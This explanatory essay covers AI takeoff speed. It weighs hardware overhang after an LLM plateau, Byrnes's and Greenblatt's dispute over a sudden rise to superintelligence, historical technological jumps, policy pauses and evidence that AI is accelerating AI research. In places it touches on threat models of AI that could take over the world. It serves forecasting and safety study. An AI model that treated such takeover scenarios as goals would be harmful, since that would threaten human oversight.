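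Epoch AI estimates that the five AI developers with the most compute used less than half of the world's AI chips at the end of 2025. A company that already had a tenth of the world's supply could expand at most tenfold by taking over existing chips, and would then have to wait for new ones. Data centres that draw more than a gigawatt take two to five years to build, and a major upgrade to a chip factory takes about two, according to Epoch AI. An overhang can make growth very fast at first, but it can't sustain that pace.

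### Whether the chips would suit a new paradigm

Manufacturers developed GPUs for video games, and AI researchers later found that they also worked well for neural networks. This is some reason to expect GPUs to suit the next paradigm, at least if it uses neural networks too. More specialised chips are less likely to be reusable. In *The Transistor Cliff*, Sarah Constantin describes the extreme case as a chip designed for exactly one type of computation. Some start-ups are now building a particular model design directly into silicon. A paradigm based on analogue computing might not be able to use today's chips at all, in which case its developers would have to wait for factories to make new ones.

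Training might also be hard to spread over many chips. A transformer learns from every position in a passage of text at the same time, so its training can use thousands of chips. An AI that learns by acting has to see the result of one action before it chooses the next. Its developers can run many copies at once, but then they have to combine what the copies learn.

Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing, gives the cost of this. If a share *s* of the work has to happen in sequence, then *N* times as many chips speed up the whole job by a factor of:

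1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

With 200 times as many chips, a job that is 1 per cent sequential runs 67 times faster, but one that is 10 per cent sequential runs only 9.6 times faster. Developers could still use an overhang to make each copy larger or to run more experiments side by side.

Ordinary LLM training has a milder version of the same problem, because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. Constantin calculated in 2023 that if memory speed became the limit, training compute could grow only threefold by 2030. It has already grown far more than that, so engineers can evidently get around such limits when enough money is at stake. They would have to redo some of that work for a new paradigm, which might take months or years.

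### Whether progress resumes or jumps

A new paradigm might be held back by a lack of data rather than compute. Byrnes suggests in *Foom & Doom 1* that a single gaming chip may be enough for the first system. If so, that system would not need a stockpile of chips, and spare chips would matter only for running copies and doing more research.

Alexander expects the compute to be ready for a new paradigm, but in the Astral Codex Ten post he doesn't predict a jump. He thinks new paradigms become useful when the old one stops improving with scale, and that scaling then continues from where it left off, at the same rate. This makes sense if companies switch as soon as a new method overtakes LLMs, because the two are about equally good then.

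For a jump to happen, the new paradigm has to overtake LLMs at a scale well below what developers can already afford. The size of the unused range is:

compute available for a training run / compute at which the new paradigm matches the best LLM

The top of this fraction grows during the plateau, and the bottom is smaller if the new paradigm is more efficient. Suppose the plateau lasts four years and the largest affordable training run grows in line with yearly chip purchases. The table gives the unused range, and in brackets the number of years that compute would take to grow that much at the old rate of 3.75-fold a year:

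| Compute needed to match the best LLM | Spending stays flat | Spending keeps growing |
|---|---|---|
| As much as the LLM used | 5 times (1.2 years) | 200 times (4 years) |
| A hundredth as much | 500 times (4.7 years) | 20,000 times (7.5 years) |

A hundredfold advantage is a little more than the 77-fold estimate for the transformer at 2017 budgets. With flat spending, an advantage of that size contributes far more to the jump than four years of better chips. People who worry about an overhang should therefore consider how efficient the new paradigm might be at least as carefully as how long the plateau lasts.

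If alternatives to LLMs already exist and the wait is only a few months, as Alexander expects, unused chips have little time to accumulate. His version then fails only if one of those alternatives is much more efficient than LLMs. But in that case somebody would probably have noticed its advantage in a small experiment, unless the advantage appears only at large scale.

Developers may also have to scale up through the unused range in steps. Zach Stein-Perlman argues in *Cruxes for overhang* that a training run of 10²⁸ operations would go better if the team had done one of 10²⁷ a year earlier. If each tenfold step took three months, a 500-fold range would take about eight months. That is long enough for outsiders to see several successive models, but much shorter than the 4.7 years in the table.

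### Evidence from chess and other technologies

Chess shows directly how much ability better software can get from old hardware. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, a supercomputer with 480 special chess chips, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. *Measuring hardware overhang* describes an experiment in which Stockfish 8, a much later program, played 10,000 games against slowed-down versions of itself and against older programs. The results imply that Stockfish 8 would match Kasparov's rating of about 2850 on an ordinary desktop chip from 1994. At its largest, the gap between old and new software equalled slightly more than ten years of hardware progress, or 100 to 1,000 times as much compute.

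Hardware can have a lot of unused potential. If somebody had written Stockfish 8 in 1994, computer chess would have improved suddenly, but programmers needed about two more decades to write it and improved their programs gradually along the way. The unused potential was smaller on even older machines, because no program can do much with a very slow chip. Leela Chess Zero, which uses a neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish to reach a rating of 3000 on an old computer. Today's AI is more like Leela than Stockfish, so the largest figures for chess may not apply to it.

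Other technologies give less support for overhangs. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for a steady trend, a pause caused by something external, and then a rapid return to the trend because inputs had improved. The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the Second World War, while engineers went on developing jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers couldn't easily get these engines until after 1958. Once jet-powered cars arrived in the early 1960s, the record rose by 164 miles per hour a year, up from 1.8, according to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*. This faster growth lasted about two years, and the record did not quite return to its old trend. Few people were spending much on the record, and a better-funded field might have put a jet engine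 in a car sooner.

AI Impacts was interested in government pauses, so it set aside cases in which progress had stopped for technical reasons, but those cases are the better comparison for a plateau in LLMs. The capacity of optical fibre grew steadily, stalled because the next generation of cables needed three separate changes to work together, and then rose quickly back to its earlier trend without exceeding it. That is a bigger jump than Alexander expects. Particle accelerators also improved in waves, slowing as each design reached its limits and speeding up when physicists found a new one. These are only two cases, though, and AI Impacts found that sudden jumps in technology more often follow accelerating progress than a pause.

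A reader of the AI Impacts post objects that progress in most technologies is limited by research on the technology itself, while progress in AI may be limited mainly by compute, which gets cheaper regardless. If that is true of the next paradigm, the rarity of overhangs in other technologies is weak evidence about AI. But the objection applies poorly to a paradigm that nobody has invented yet, because research is the bottleneck until somebody invents it.

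### Deliberate pauses

Governments could create a plateau by banning training runs above a certain size. Opponents of a pause often argue that it would create an overhang and make AI more dangerous once the pause ended. Stein-Perlman compares two simple models. In one, developers catch up with where they would have been without the pause. In the other, progress resumes at its old rate, so a five-year pause delays progress by five years.

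Suppose AI would become dangerous in three years without a pause, but governments stop all progress for the next five. If developers then catch up completely over the sixth year, AI becomes dangerous after about five and a half years. The pause delays dangerous AI by two and a half years, but progress from today's AI to dangerous AI takes six months instead of three years. If progress instead resumes at the old rate, AI becomes dangerous after eight years, three years after the pause ends.

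*Against “argument from overhang risk”* says people often don't make clear whether they think an overhang would make a pause harmful or only less helpful. In the example, even complete catch-up leaves the date later than it would have been without the pause. To show that the pause does harm, an opponent has to argue that the time lost during the climb is worth more than the extra years before it. Stein-Perlman thinks time probably is more valuable near the end, when safety researchers have more powerful models to study. But the comparison also depends on how people use the extra years, and five years of serious preparation could be worth a faster climb.

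AI progress is unlikely to catch up completely after a pause, because AI companies would lose revenue, investors and staff, and miss out on experience training larger models. AI Impacts adds that governments rarely lift a ban all at once. Biologists stopped some experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974 and resumed them the next year under strict guidelines. Gradually raising a limit on the size of training runs would also avoid a sudden jump in the computing power they use. But a court could strike down the limit suddenly, or a government might abandon it after a rival country's breakthrough.

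Byrnes has a different objection to pausing giant training runs. In *AI doom from an LLM-plateau-ist perspective* he says a pause is probably good if LLMs will lead to world-changing AI, but probably counterproductive if something very different will. In the second case, a better algorithm is still missing, and he guesses that companies prevented from scaling up would put more effort into finding one. He would rather persuade researchers to stop publishing ideas that bring AGI closer, although he doubts this would gain much time.

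Stein-Perlman doubts that effort moves so easily from scaling to algorithms. People who build large training runs may not be the right people to invent new methods. The companies also did not seem to lack money for research, so he asks why they weren't already making faster progress on algorithms if they could. Some better algorithms become useful only at large scale, so a pause would delay their discovery.

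That reply was more convincing in 2023 than it is now, when AI companies compete for scarce chips. If a law limits the size of a single training run but not the number of chips a company may own, the company can use the chips that would have trained a giant model for thousands of smaller experiments. Some of those experiments could help find a new paradigm, particularly if Byrnes is right that researchers can develop it with small models. Stein-Perlman points out that policies that make compute more expensive do not create an overhang the way a cap on training runs can. Such policies would also leave companies with fewer chips for the experiments that worry Byrnes.

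## From first usefulness to superintelligence

Spare chips would speed up a new paradigm's rise only if a shortage of compute were holding it back, and Byrnes expects very few obstacles of any kind. In *Foom & Doom 1* he argues that researchers have yet to find a fairly simple learning algorithm, very different from an LLM's, and that training it to human level will take about one gaming chip. Once it does something impressive that LLMs can't, he thinks turning it into superintelligence will take 0 to 30 person-years of research over zero to two years, even if AI does none of the research. People in the field call such a sudden rise "foom".

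Byrnes estimates that more than 95 per cent of people working on AI safety and governance disagree with him, because they think LLMs are on a smooth path to superintelligence. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, replied in comments under the post. He gives only about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligence will come basically from scaling up LLMs. But he gives about a 3 per cent chance that a small team with less computing power than 32 H100 chips will take a system from unimpressive to superintelligent within two weeks, before any larger group has built powerful AI. That scenario is much narrower than Byrnes's, which could take two years. Greenblatt gives a 10 per cent chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, there will be a sudden jump worth at least two years of ordinary progress.

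### One design for every job

Byrnes's main evidence that the algorithm exists is the human brain, which learns almost everything with one fairly uniform structure. He thinks most people underestimate what an AI like that could do. He expects that neither people nor AI will have to adapt it to each new kind of work, whereas economists tend to assume that people will, and those who expect AGI from LLMs think AI eventually will. Eight billion people share basically one brain design, and someone learning to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot gets much better at it within hours. If an AI could learn like that, any improvement to its learning would improve its performance at every job.

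A commenter replied that it makes little difference whether an AI learns a job directly or designs its own training for it, as long as this is quick and cheap. Byrnes answered with the example of running a restaurant. An LLM developer might collect emails and files from many successful restaurants, or build a simulated restaurant for the model to practise in. No human restaurant owner has needed to do either. Collecting such data can be slow and expensive, and for some jobs the data doesn't exist. Not needing it is an advantage for Byrnes's kind of AI, but mainly in work where examples are scarce and results take a long time to appear.

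Greenblatt also objects that a simple algorithm can take years to develop, as LLMs did. In July 2026 Byrnes added a reply to the post. He thinks people exaggerate how many separate improvements LLMs needed, and that the real ones arose largely because LLMs rely on huge amounts of data and compute, which brain-like AI would not. Much of the measured gain in LLM efficiency comes from two ideas that matter mostly in large training runs, which partly supports him.

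### Training on one gaming chip

GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Byrnes expects the new kind of AI to reach human level with less than a thousandth of that, starting from nothing. This might take many months on a single gaming chip, so he expects researchers to use about ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. These figures roughly agree, since ten H100s can do about 10¹⁶ operations a second and at full speed would complete 2 × 10²², a thousandth of GPT-4's total, in 23 days.

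The estimate depends on his opinions about what the brain computes, and others disagree. One commenter put a human lifetime of brain activity at roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, 15 times his estimate, which would have cost about $200,000 in 2025. Another thought it was a mistake to count operations, because the brain's strength lies in moving signals between a vast number of connections. That commenter said matching the brain would take 5,000 GPUs, but got the figure from OpenAI's o3 model and hadn't checked it. A small company could afford the $200,000, but 5,000 GPUs would require substantial investment.

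Greenblatt objects mainly to the order of events. He expects that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming chip, somebody will use a much larger cluster to train a less efficient version that automates big parts of AI research. An early version that needed a thousand times as much compute as Byrnes's final one would need about as much as GPT-4 did, which many companies can now afford.

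For this to happen, somebody has to see the algorithm's promise while it is still inefficient. Byrnes thinks the new paradigm will struggle to attract attention or money until it can do things that LLMs can't. Greenblatt is more convincing on this point. Investors have already put more than $3.3 billion into start-ups with unproven alternatives to LLMs, so a researcher with encouraging results from a small model could probably find someone to pay for a bigger one. The exception would be an algorithm that gives no encouraging results until it is nearly finished.

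### The last 30 person-years

Byrnes starts counting his 30 person-years when the new paradigm is clearly relevant to AGI. By then it might help with AI or bioweapons research, open up a huge market, or just be visibly intelligent. LLMs passed this point long ago. Until the new paradigm passes it, he expects it to be about as obscure as probabilistic programming, a branch of computing that does well on a few benchmarks and has some enthusiastic supporters but little influence. Getting that far may take a lot of work, none of which counts towards the 30 person-years. By his reckoning, *AI 2027*, a scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence, puts the same gap at millions of person-years.

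Byrnes expects the gap to be so small because of how brain-like AI would learn. LLMs gain impressive abilities early by imitating human text, but he argues that this makes it hard for them to get far beyond existing human knowledge. Brain-like AI would have to work its way up to human understanding. He compares this to deaf children in Nicaragua who, with no grammatical language to copy, created a new sign language. An LLM trained without any grammatical language would not invent one. He thinks that anything capable of stopping brain-like AI short of superintelligence would also have stopped it from using language or doing useful intellectual work. Once developers overcome those obstacles, they can give the AI more neurons, run it faster, make it more curious, and let copies share what they learn.

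Greenblatt replies that developers could also train the new kind of AI on human text, or combine it with LLMs. Either approach would make early versions useful sooner, at a lower level of ability, and progress would look more gradual. Byrnes thinks imitation would interfere with learning. In his example, Alice asks Bob what he means when he says something she doesn't understand, whereas an LLM trained on Bob's words learns to produce them in similar situations. Byrnes suspects that giving Alice this habit would make her learn more slowly.

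Greenblatt doubts that LLMs only learn to repeat what they see, since training on miscellaneous code makes them better in many other contexts. LLMs have since proved new theorems, which supports his view. Nobody has seen Byrnes's algorithm, so it is uncertain whether imitation would also combine well with it.

Byrnes challenges anyone who expects gradual progress to name a bottleneck that would let an AI do impressive things but keep it from becoming superintelligent despite hundreds of person-years of experiments. Greenblatt answers that the AI might be inefficient at first, needing a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime to match top experts, and that closing this gap would take real research. If efficiency tripled every year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate for LLMs, a thousandfold gain would take a little over six years. At the tenfold yearly rate that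 Anson Ho guesses, it would take three.

Byrnes expects brain research to provide a shortcut. He thinks that once people understand in outline how the brain learns, they can copy any tricks they still need from about 100,000 existing papers on the details. Greenblatt thinks this could happen but probably won't, particularly before AI can do the research itself. Nobody yet has the outline needed to make sense of the papers, so their usefulness is hard to judge.

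### Could a half-finished brain be useful?

Another commenter used evolution to argue for gradual progress. Evolution mostly keeps small changes that help an animal straight away, so it must have built the brain's algorithm out of many parts that were each useful when they first appeared. If there are 20 such parts, researchers might find 12, build an AGI that is extremely expensive or no more capable than an unskilled worker, and then need years to find the other eight. The commenter admitted that one part might still provide most of the benefit.

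The best reply is that researchers don't have to find the parts in the order in which evolution added them. Engineers developed the modern steam engine through a series of cruder engines that all worked, but someone who copies a finished engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until the last piece is in place. Rats may also have all the important parts already, and later evolution may only have solved the problems of supplying a bigger brain with blood and protecting it from cancer. AI researchers wouldn't face those problems, because they could make their model bigger by changing a number and buying more chips.

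Byrnes accepts that an incomplete version might work to some extent, but he doesn't expect it to impress anyone when LLMs are already so capable. This is plausible for an AI with 12 of the 20 parts, which might have amazed people in 2015 but might go unnoticed today. But if each part took 30 person-years to find, his estimate requires that at most one part still be missing when the AI first does something LLMs can't. As the commenter pointed out, Byrnes's reasons for expecting a lot of work before that moment don't show that little work remains after it.

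### From research effort to calendar time

A team of 15 people would need two years to do 30 person-years of research, and 360 people would need a month. Byrnes's upper limit of two years therefore allows for a fairly small team. At the lower limit, one training run takes the AI past both thresholds, perhaps within the same week. The resulting superintelligence could study an unfamiliar subject for a day and understand it better than any human expert.

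Bostrom's *Superintelligence* has a simple formula for the speed of such a rise:

rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the AI, and recalcitrance is how hard the AI is to improve. People who expect a fast takeoff from LLMs usually think recalcitrance is high and rising, but AI will do so much of the research that optimisation power will rise even faster. Byrnes expects recalcitrance to be very low in the new paradigm, so ordinary human effort would be enough for a fast takeoff, and AI that improved itself would only make it faster.

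Byrnes doubts that the developers would release products along the way. They wouldn't need the revenue to pay for chips, and an engineer who spent months preparing the current version for customers could have spent them making a much better one. A developer could choose to slow down, but only if it was far ahead of everyone else and kept the algorithm secret. He thinks slowing down would add months at best.

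Greenblatt expects takeoff to last between six months and a few years, depending on what one counts, with some chance of about a decade. His range overlaps with Byrnes's, so their estimates alone may not settle the argument. They disagree more about what people would see first. Greenblatt expects expensive, imperfect versions from well-funded companies, while Byrnes thinks superintelligence could appear in a world much like today's, before its developers have finished testing it.

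### How quickly AI passed human players at Go and chess

Byrnes compares brain-like AI to AlphaZero, the self-taught game-playing program. He says it took a lot of work to get the program to the level of a skilled human, but very little more to make it far better than any human. Greenblatt tried to measure how much more work it took, using the closely related AlphaGo Zero.

Greenblatt measures skill in standard deviations, a measure of how widely skill varies among players. If skill follows a bell curve, a player two standard deviations above the median beats about 98 per cent of the others. Between the 15th and 40th hours of one training run, AlphaGo Zero rose from the level of about the 1,000th-best human to somewhat better than the best. It gained about 1.9 standard deviations with a little less than three times the compute, or roughly 4 for every tenfold increase. Comparing two moments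 in the same run can exaggerate the pace, partly because a model of that size isn't the best choice for every compute budget, so he estimates 2 to 4 standard deviations per tenfold increase.

He puts a skilled player at 2 standard deviations above the median and a strongly superhuman program at 7.5. If *g* is the gain in standard deviations from each tenfold increase in compute, the compute has to grow by a factor of:

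10^(5.5/g)

This gives 24 when *g* is 4 and about 560 when *g* is 2. Greenblatt's own rounded range is 30 to 300. The table also shows how long each increase would take if effective compute grew tenfold a year, as Genewein and colleagues estimate for LLMs:

| Gain per tenfold compute | Increase needed | Time at tenfold yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| 4 standard deviations | 24 times | 1.4 years |
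| 2 standard deviations | 560 times | 2.7 years |
| 1.2 standard deviations | 38,000 times | 4.6 years |

Greenblatt explains his estimate of 1.2 for LLMs around the level of top humans in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* GPT-4 scored about one standard deviation higher than GPT-3.5 on exams designed for people, with perhaps 10 to 30 times the effective compute. OpenAI's first reasoning models improved at a similar rate in programming contests. He stresses that the uncertainty is huge. The figure for Go might fall to about 1 if the program couldn't search through possible moves during a game.

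A new paradigm could be more like the brain than like an LLM. Redwood Research estimates from the link between brain size and IQ that a tenfold increase in training compute might raise ability by 2 to 6 standard deviations. At the top of that range, an eightfold increase would be enough to go from skilled to strongly superhuman. Developers who already had spare chips wouldn't have to wait for compute to grow, so this could take only as long as the training runs.

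Progress in game-playing programs looks much slower over their longer history. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that computers took at least 30 years to go from beginner to superhuman play, which they reached in 2017. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) gives about 49 years for chess. Scott Alexander once found it convincing that AI would pass quickly from the worst human performance to the best, but writes in *Where the falling Einstein meets the rising mouse* that Grace's evidence suggests otherwise. AI Impacts' *The slow traversal of 'human-level'* adds that translation and driving software have also improved gradually. If general AI combines many such skills, its overall ability probably won't rise much faster than they do.

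People who expect a sudden rise can point to the end of the same history. By 2011 the best Go programs played like strong amateurs. In October 2015 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, and five months later it beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world. If 20 people worked full time on the program between the two matches, they did about eight person-years of work, well within Byrnes's range. He compares LLMs to the older Go programs and the next paradigm to AlphaGo.

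Greenblatt replies that this comparison doesn't lead to Byrnes's conclusion. If AI followed the same path as Go, LLMs would first automate a large share of human work, and the new paradigm would then take a year or two and enormous computing resources to overtake the best people. AlphaGo came from a well-funded laboratory owned by Google, and its first version learned from human games. Go therefore supports Byrnes's view that the last step might need little research, and Greenblatt's view that a well-funded laboratory is likely to take it. But Go probably makes the step look easier than it would be for general AI, because a Go program can play millions of games against itself and always find out who won.

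### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2021

Before ChatGPT existed, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) had a version of this argument in a written debate about takeoff. It began with Eliezer Yudkowsky's running commentary on Christiano's essay "Takeoff speeds". Yudkowsky had been warning for years that AI might improve itself to superintelligence very suddenly.

Christiano argues that before anyone builds an incredibly intelligent AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that will already transform the world. His reasoning is partly economic. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier somebody could have raised half as much to train one that merely transformed it, and made enormous profits in the meantime. People should therefore see dramatic effects before the most dangerous systems exist.

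Yudkowsky agreed that there would be a slightly worse AI but thought it might have very little effect. He gave the example of the first nuclear reactor, which could almost sustain a chain reaction an hour before it did. If every 1,000 neutrons produce 999 in the next generation, their number falls by a factor of 22,000 over 10,000 generations, but if they produce 1,001, it rises by the same factor.

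Yudkowsky's favourite example was the chimpanzee, which he said has at least 95 per cent of the "brain tech" that humans have, but nowhere near 10 per cent of the impact on the world. Christiano's explanation is that evolution did not select chimps for usefulness. AI developers are trying to make AI useful, so if general intelligence helps, they will build it in as early as they can, even if that is somewhat slower or more expensive. Yudkowsky thought this missed the main lesson, which is that a fairly small change to a brain can make it capable in many fields at once. The chimp example shows that such a change is possible, but it is weaker evidence that AI developers would miss every useful stage in between.

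They also disagreed about Go. Christiano thought Yudkowsky exaggerated how far AlphaGo had departed from the trend, and expected progress to look smoother after accounting for the money DeepMind had spent. Sudden advances are easier in a field that few people have invested in, and he predicted that AGI would be nothing like that because companies would by then have spent trillions on research. Yudkowsky later offered a counterexample in a conversation with Christiano. A program called EfficientZero had reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames of play, a big jump in an area where DeepMind had already put in substantial effort.

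Events since 2021 have mostly gone the way Christiano expected. He predicted that poor coding assistants would be followed by slightly better ones, which would speed up programming significantly before anything more extreme happened. METR's time horizons have since grown rapidly but fairly steadily. He also estimated spending on AI research at about $10 billion a year and expected it to grow enormously. Spending on AI chips and data centres alone is now close to $1 trillion a year.

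Greenblatt counts this investment as evidence for gradual takeoff, by about two to one. Someone who was 90 per cent confident in a sudden rise should therefore drop to 82 per cent. Byrnes has less reason to change his mind than Yudkowsky did, because he expects LLMs to keep improving and thinks the danger will come from something else. Rob Bensinger raised a similar point in a later discussion between Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky. Whether there is an algorithm for human-level scientific reasoning that needs little compute is a fact about the physical world. Smooth progress in other inventions can make such an algorithm seem less likely, but can't rule it out.

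### Sudden jumps in other technologies

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) examined how often technology makes sudden jumps. It used Katja Grace's measure, which expresses the size of a jump in years of progress at the earlier rate. In its example, a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining two units a year. If it now reaches 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, so the jump counts as 95 years.

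The researchers examined 38 trends and found 63 events that caused jumps of at least ten years. Many of the trends were too irregular for a jump to mean much. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists ten events that clearly broke with the earlier trend by more than a century:

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
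| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Paris Gun | Greatest altitude reached | 227 |
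| Nuclear weapons | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| Intercontinental missiles | Speed of carrying weapons across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, YBa₂Cu₃O₇ | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one jump of this kind. But AI Impacts mostly chose cases that already looked sudden, so the rate for technology in general is probably lower. *A prior for technological discontinuities*, a separate survey, found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies. It guesses that a third of those would meet AI Impacts' standard, which would make the rate 8 per cent.

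Several of the jumps involved a threshold. The Wright brothers' first aeroplane flew at about the speed of an ocean liner but could go only a few hundred feet. Planes improved for 16 years before one crossed the Atlantic nonstop, at about four times the speed of the fastest liner. This would have astonished anyone who followed only the record for crossing the ocean, though someone who followed aeroplanes could have expected it. Byrnes's scenario is similar, with LLMs as the ships, but he expects the planes to spend far less than 16 years improving in public.

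Nuclear weapons are the closest match to his view, because they depended on recently discovered physics. Chemical explosives had improved about fourfold in a thousand years, and the first atomic bombs were more than 2,000 times as powerful for their weight as the best of them. But the Manhattan Project cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, so it was not the work of a few people with cheap equipment. AI Impacts also found no clear evidence that nuclear weapons were a cheaper way to produce an explosion.

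Trends in particular features of products averaged 4.6 jumps each, compared with 0.7 for other measures. The *Great Eastern* was far bigger than any earlier ship but never filled its holds, and the Paris Gun sacrificed accuracy and destructive power to fire very high. This fits Christiano's expectation that progress is smoother where people are trying hardest. General intelligence is one of the things AI companies want most, so it may be less likely to jump. But in 14 of the 15 trends whose growth rate changed sharply, at least one such change coincided with a jump, so a jump may mark the beginning of faster progress.

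Neither of the two AI trends in the study contained a jump of even ten years. AlexNet, the neural network that popularised deep learning in 2012, was only a few years ahead of earlier progress in image recognition. The best chess programs improved so smoothly between 1984 and 2018 that Grace found it striking when one was four years ahead of the trend. This partly answers Christiano's question to Yudkowsky about whether neural networks had caused a noticeable jump in chess.

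This is much less reassuring than it seems, because a jump that is small by AI Impacts' standard could be very large for AI. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, ten years of progress, the minimum for a moderate jump, is a factor of ten billion. By Greenblatt's estimate for Go, going from skilled to strongly superhuman takes 30 to 300 times more compute, or one and a half to two and a half years of progress. An AI could therefore go from skilled to strongly superhuman overnight without AI Impacts counting it as even a moderate jump.

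### What would settle the argument

LLMs could refute Byrnes's premise that AGI needs a new paradigm. His test of AGI is whether AI could write a business plan, found a company and grow it to $1 billion a year in revenue without human help. He doesn't expect LLMs ever to manage this. If one did, there would be no need to ask how fast a new paradigm would have to advance to reach AGI. Conversely, a commenter argued that if LLMs haven't automated AI research by about 2030 to 2032, it becomes much more likely that AGI needs a new paradigm.

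Hybrids would provide evidence sooner. If developers added a brain-like learning method to an LLM and the combination kept improving over several versions, that would support Greenblatt's view. Byrnes's view would gain support if such hybrids repeatedly performed no better than ordinary LLMs, while a small model trained without human text began to invent language or solve unfamiliar problems. The absence of impressive brain-like AI today favours neither view, since both Greenblatt and Byrnes would expect none before the discovery.

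The amount of compute needed for the first impressive version would be a more direct test. If it needed a large data centre and performed like an expensive, mediocre employee, that would fit Greenblatt's account. If a university group had trained it on ten chips, Byrnes would have been right about the compute and might well be right about the rest.

Byrnes's estimate of 30 person-years is the easiest part to check, because the count starts with a public event, when the new kind of AI clearly does something important that LLMs can't. If 500 researchers then worked on it full time, they would use up the 30 person-years in about three weeks. If the AI were still worse than human experts several months later, Byrnes would have badly underestimated the work.

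## AI systems that help find the next paradigm

LLMs could stop short of AGI and still be good enough at AI research to find the paradigm that replaces them. A plateau would then delay AGI much less than most forecasts suggest, because they assume that people will find the new paradigm at something like the pace of past research.

### A hazard rate with a speed-up

A simple way to allow for help from AI is to multiply the hazard rate for a new paradigm, the yearly chance of finding it if nobody has yet, by the speed of research:

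h(t) = h₀ × s(t)

Here h₀ is the hazard rate at the old pace, and s(t) is how many times faster research runs at time *t*. If h₀ is 3 per cent a year and AI makes research run three times as fast, the rate becomes 9 per cent. The chance of a discovery within some period is 1 − e^(−H), where H is the hazard rate added up over that period. Over ten years H is 0.3 at the old pace and 0.9 with the speed-up, so the chance rises from 26 to 59 per cent.

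| Speed of research | Found within 5 years | Found within 10 years | Median wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 14% | 26% | 23 years |
| Rises steadily to 3 times over four years, then stays there | 28% | 54% | 9 years |
| 3 times from the start | 36% | 59% | 7.7 years |
| Doubles every year | 74% | Almost 100% | 4.1 years |

When the speed doubles every year, the starting rate has little effect on the median wait. Lowering h₀ from 3 per cent to 1 per cent would lengthen it only from 4.1 to 5.6 years. Someone who thinks new paradigms are very rare can therefore still expect one soon, provided they also think the speed-up will keep growing.

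The formula assumes that each unit of research is equally likely to succeed, no matter how much has already failed. Alexander's rule is more cautious, because it treats every year without a successor to the transformer as evidence that successors are hard to find. If each future year counts as three, the rule's median wait falls from nine years to three, but there is still a 23 per cent chance that no successor appears within ten years.

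The speed-up also has to apply to research that could find a new paradigm. Suppose that companies with the best models contribute 1 percentage point of the 3 per cent hazard rate, and everybody else contributes 2. If the companies' research runs 3 times as fast and everybody else's runs 1.2 times as fast, the hazard rate rises to 5.4 per cent, well short of the 9 per cent it would reach if all the research ran 3 times as fast. If the companies use their extra speed only to improve LLMs, their contribution stays at 1 percentage point.

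### Tools or researchers

Byrnes expects s(t) to stay close to 1. He took this view in 2025 and repeated it in June 2026, saying that LLMs are, and always will be, worse than people at research that produces a new paradigm. He expects them to help the way PyTorch (a free library for building neural networks) and GitHub (a site for sharing code) already do. Such tools save researchers a lot of time but don't multiply the amount of thinking that goes into the problem. His estimate of 5 to 25 years assumes business as usual. If research ran three times as fast from the start, that range would shrink to about 2 to 8 years.

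One critic agrees with this description of the LLMs of 2026 but thinks AI companies could follow a fairly smooth path from them to dangerous AGI over several years. Another expects LLMs to invent new architectures and training methods until the result no longer looks much like an LLM. That critic thinks much of machine learning research suits reinforcement learning, because a program can measure how well a newly trained model performs. However, the experiments take a long time and a lot of compute.

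The same disagreement appears in *When AI Builds AI*, Newman, Khan and colleagues' report on an expert workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology held in July 2025. Some observers see the growing use of AI in research as a sign that full automation is coming, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

Even if Byrnes is right about what LLMs cannot do, s(t) could be well above 1. By Amdahl's law, if thinking that only people can do takes up a third of the time needed to find a paradigm, and AI does everything else almost instantly, research runs about three times as fast, but only 1.1 times as fast if that thinking takes up nine tenths. So Byrnes needs the stronger claim that the thinking takes up most of the time. That may be true of someone puzzling over a theory of the cortex, but it is less likely for a team that spends most of its time writing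 code and running experiments.

### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most direct evidence about s(t) comes from a single company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The team examined performance data for released and unreleased models, training compute and staffing figures, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. It was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain why Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. It tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025.

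The factor of two depends on the method. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across METR's analyses of the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. With unreleased models included, it is hard to argue that progress made a single jump at Claude Mythos, Anthropic's strongest line of models, and otherwise kept the same pace. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could reach that conclusion. METR warns that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure about it.

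One reason to give the result some weight anyway is that METR had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz. He also reports that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

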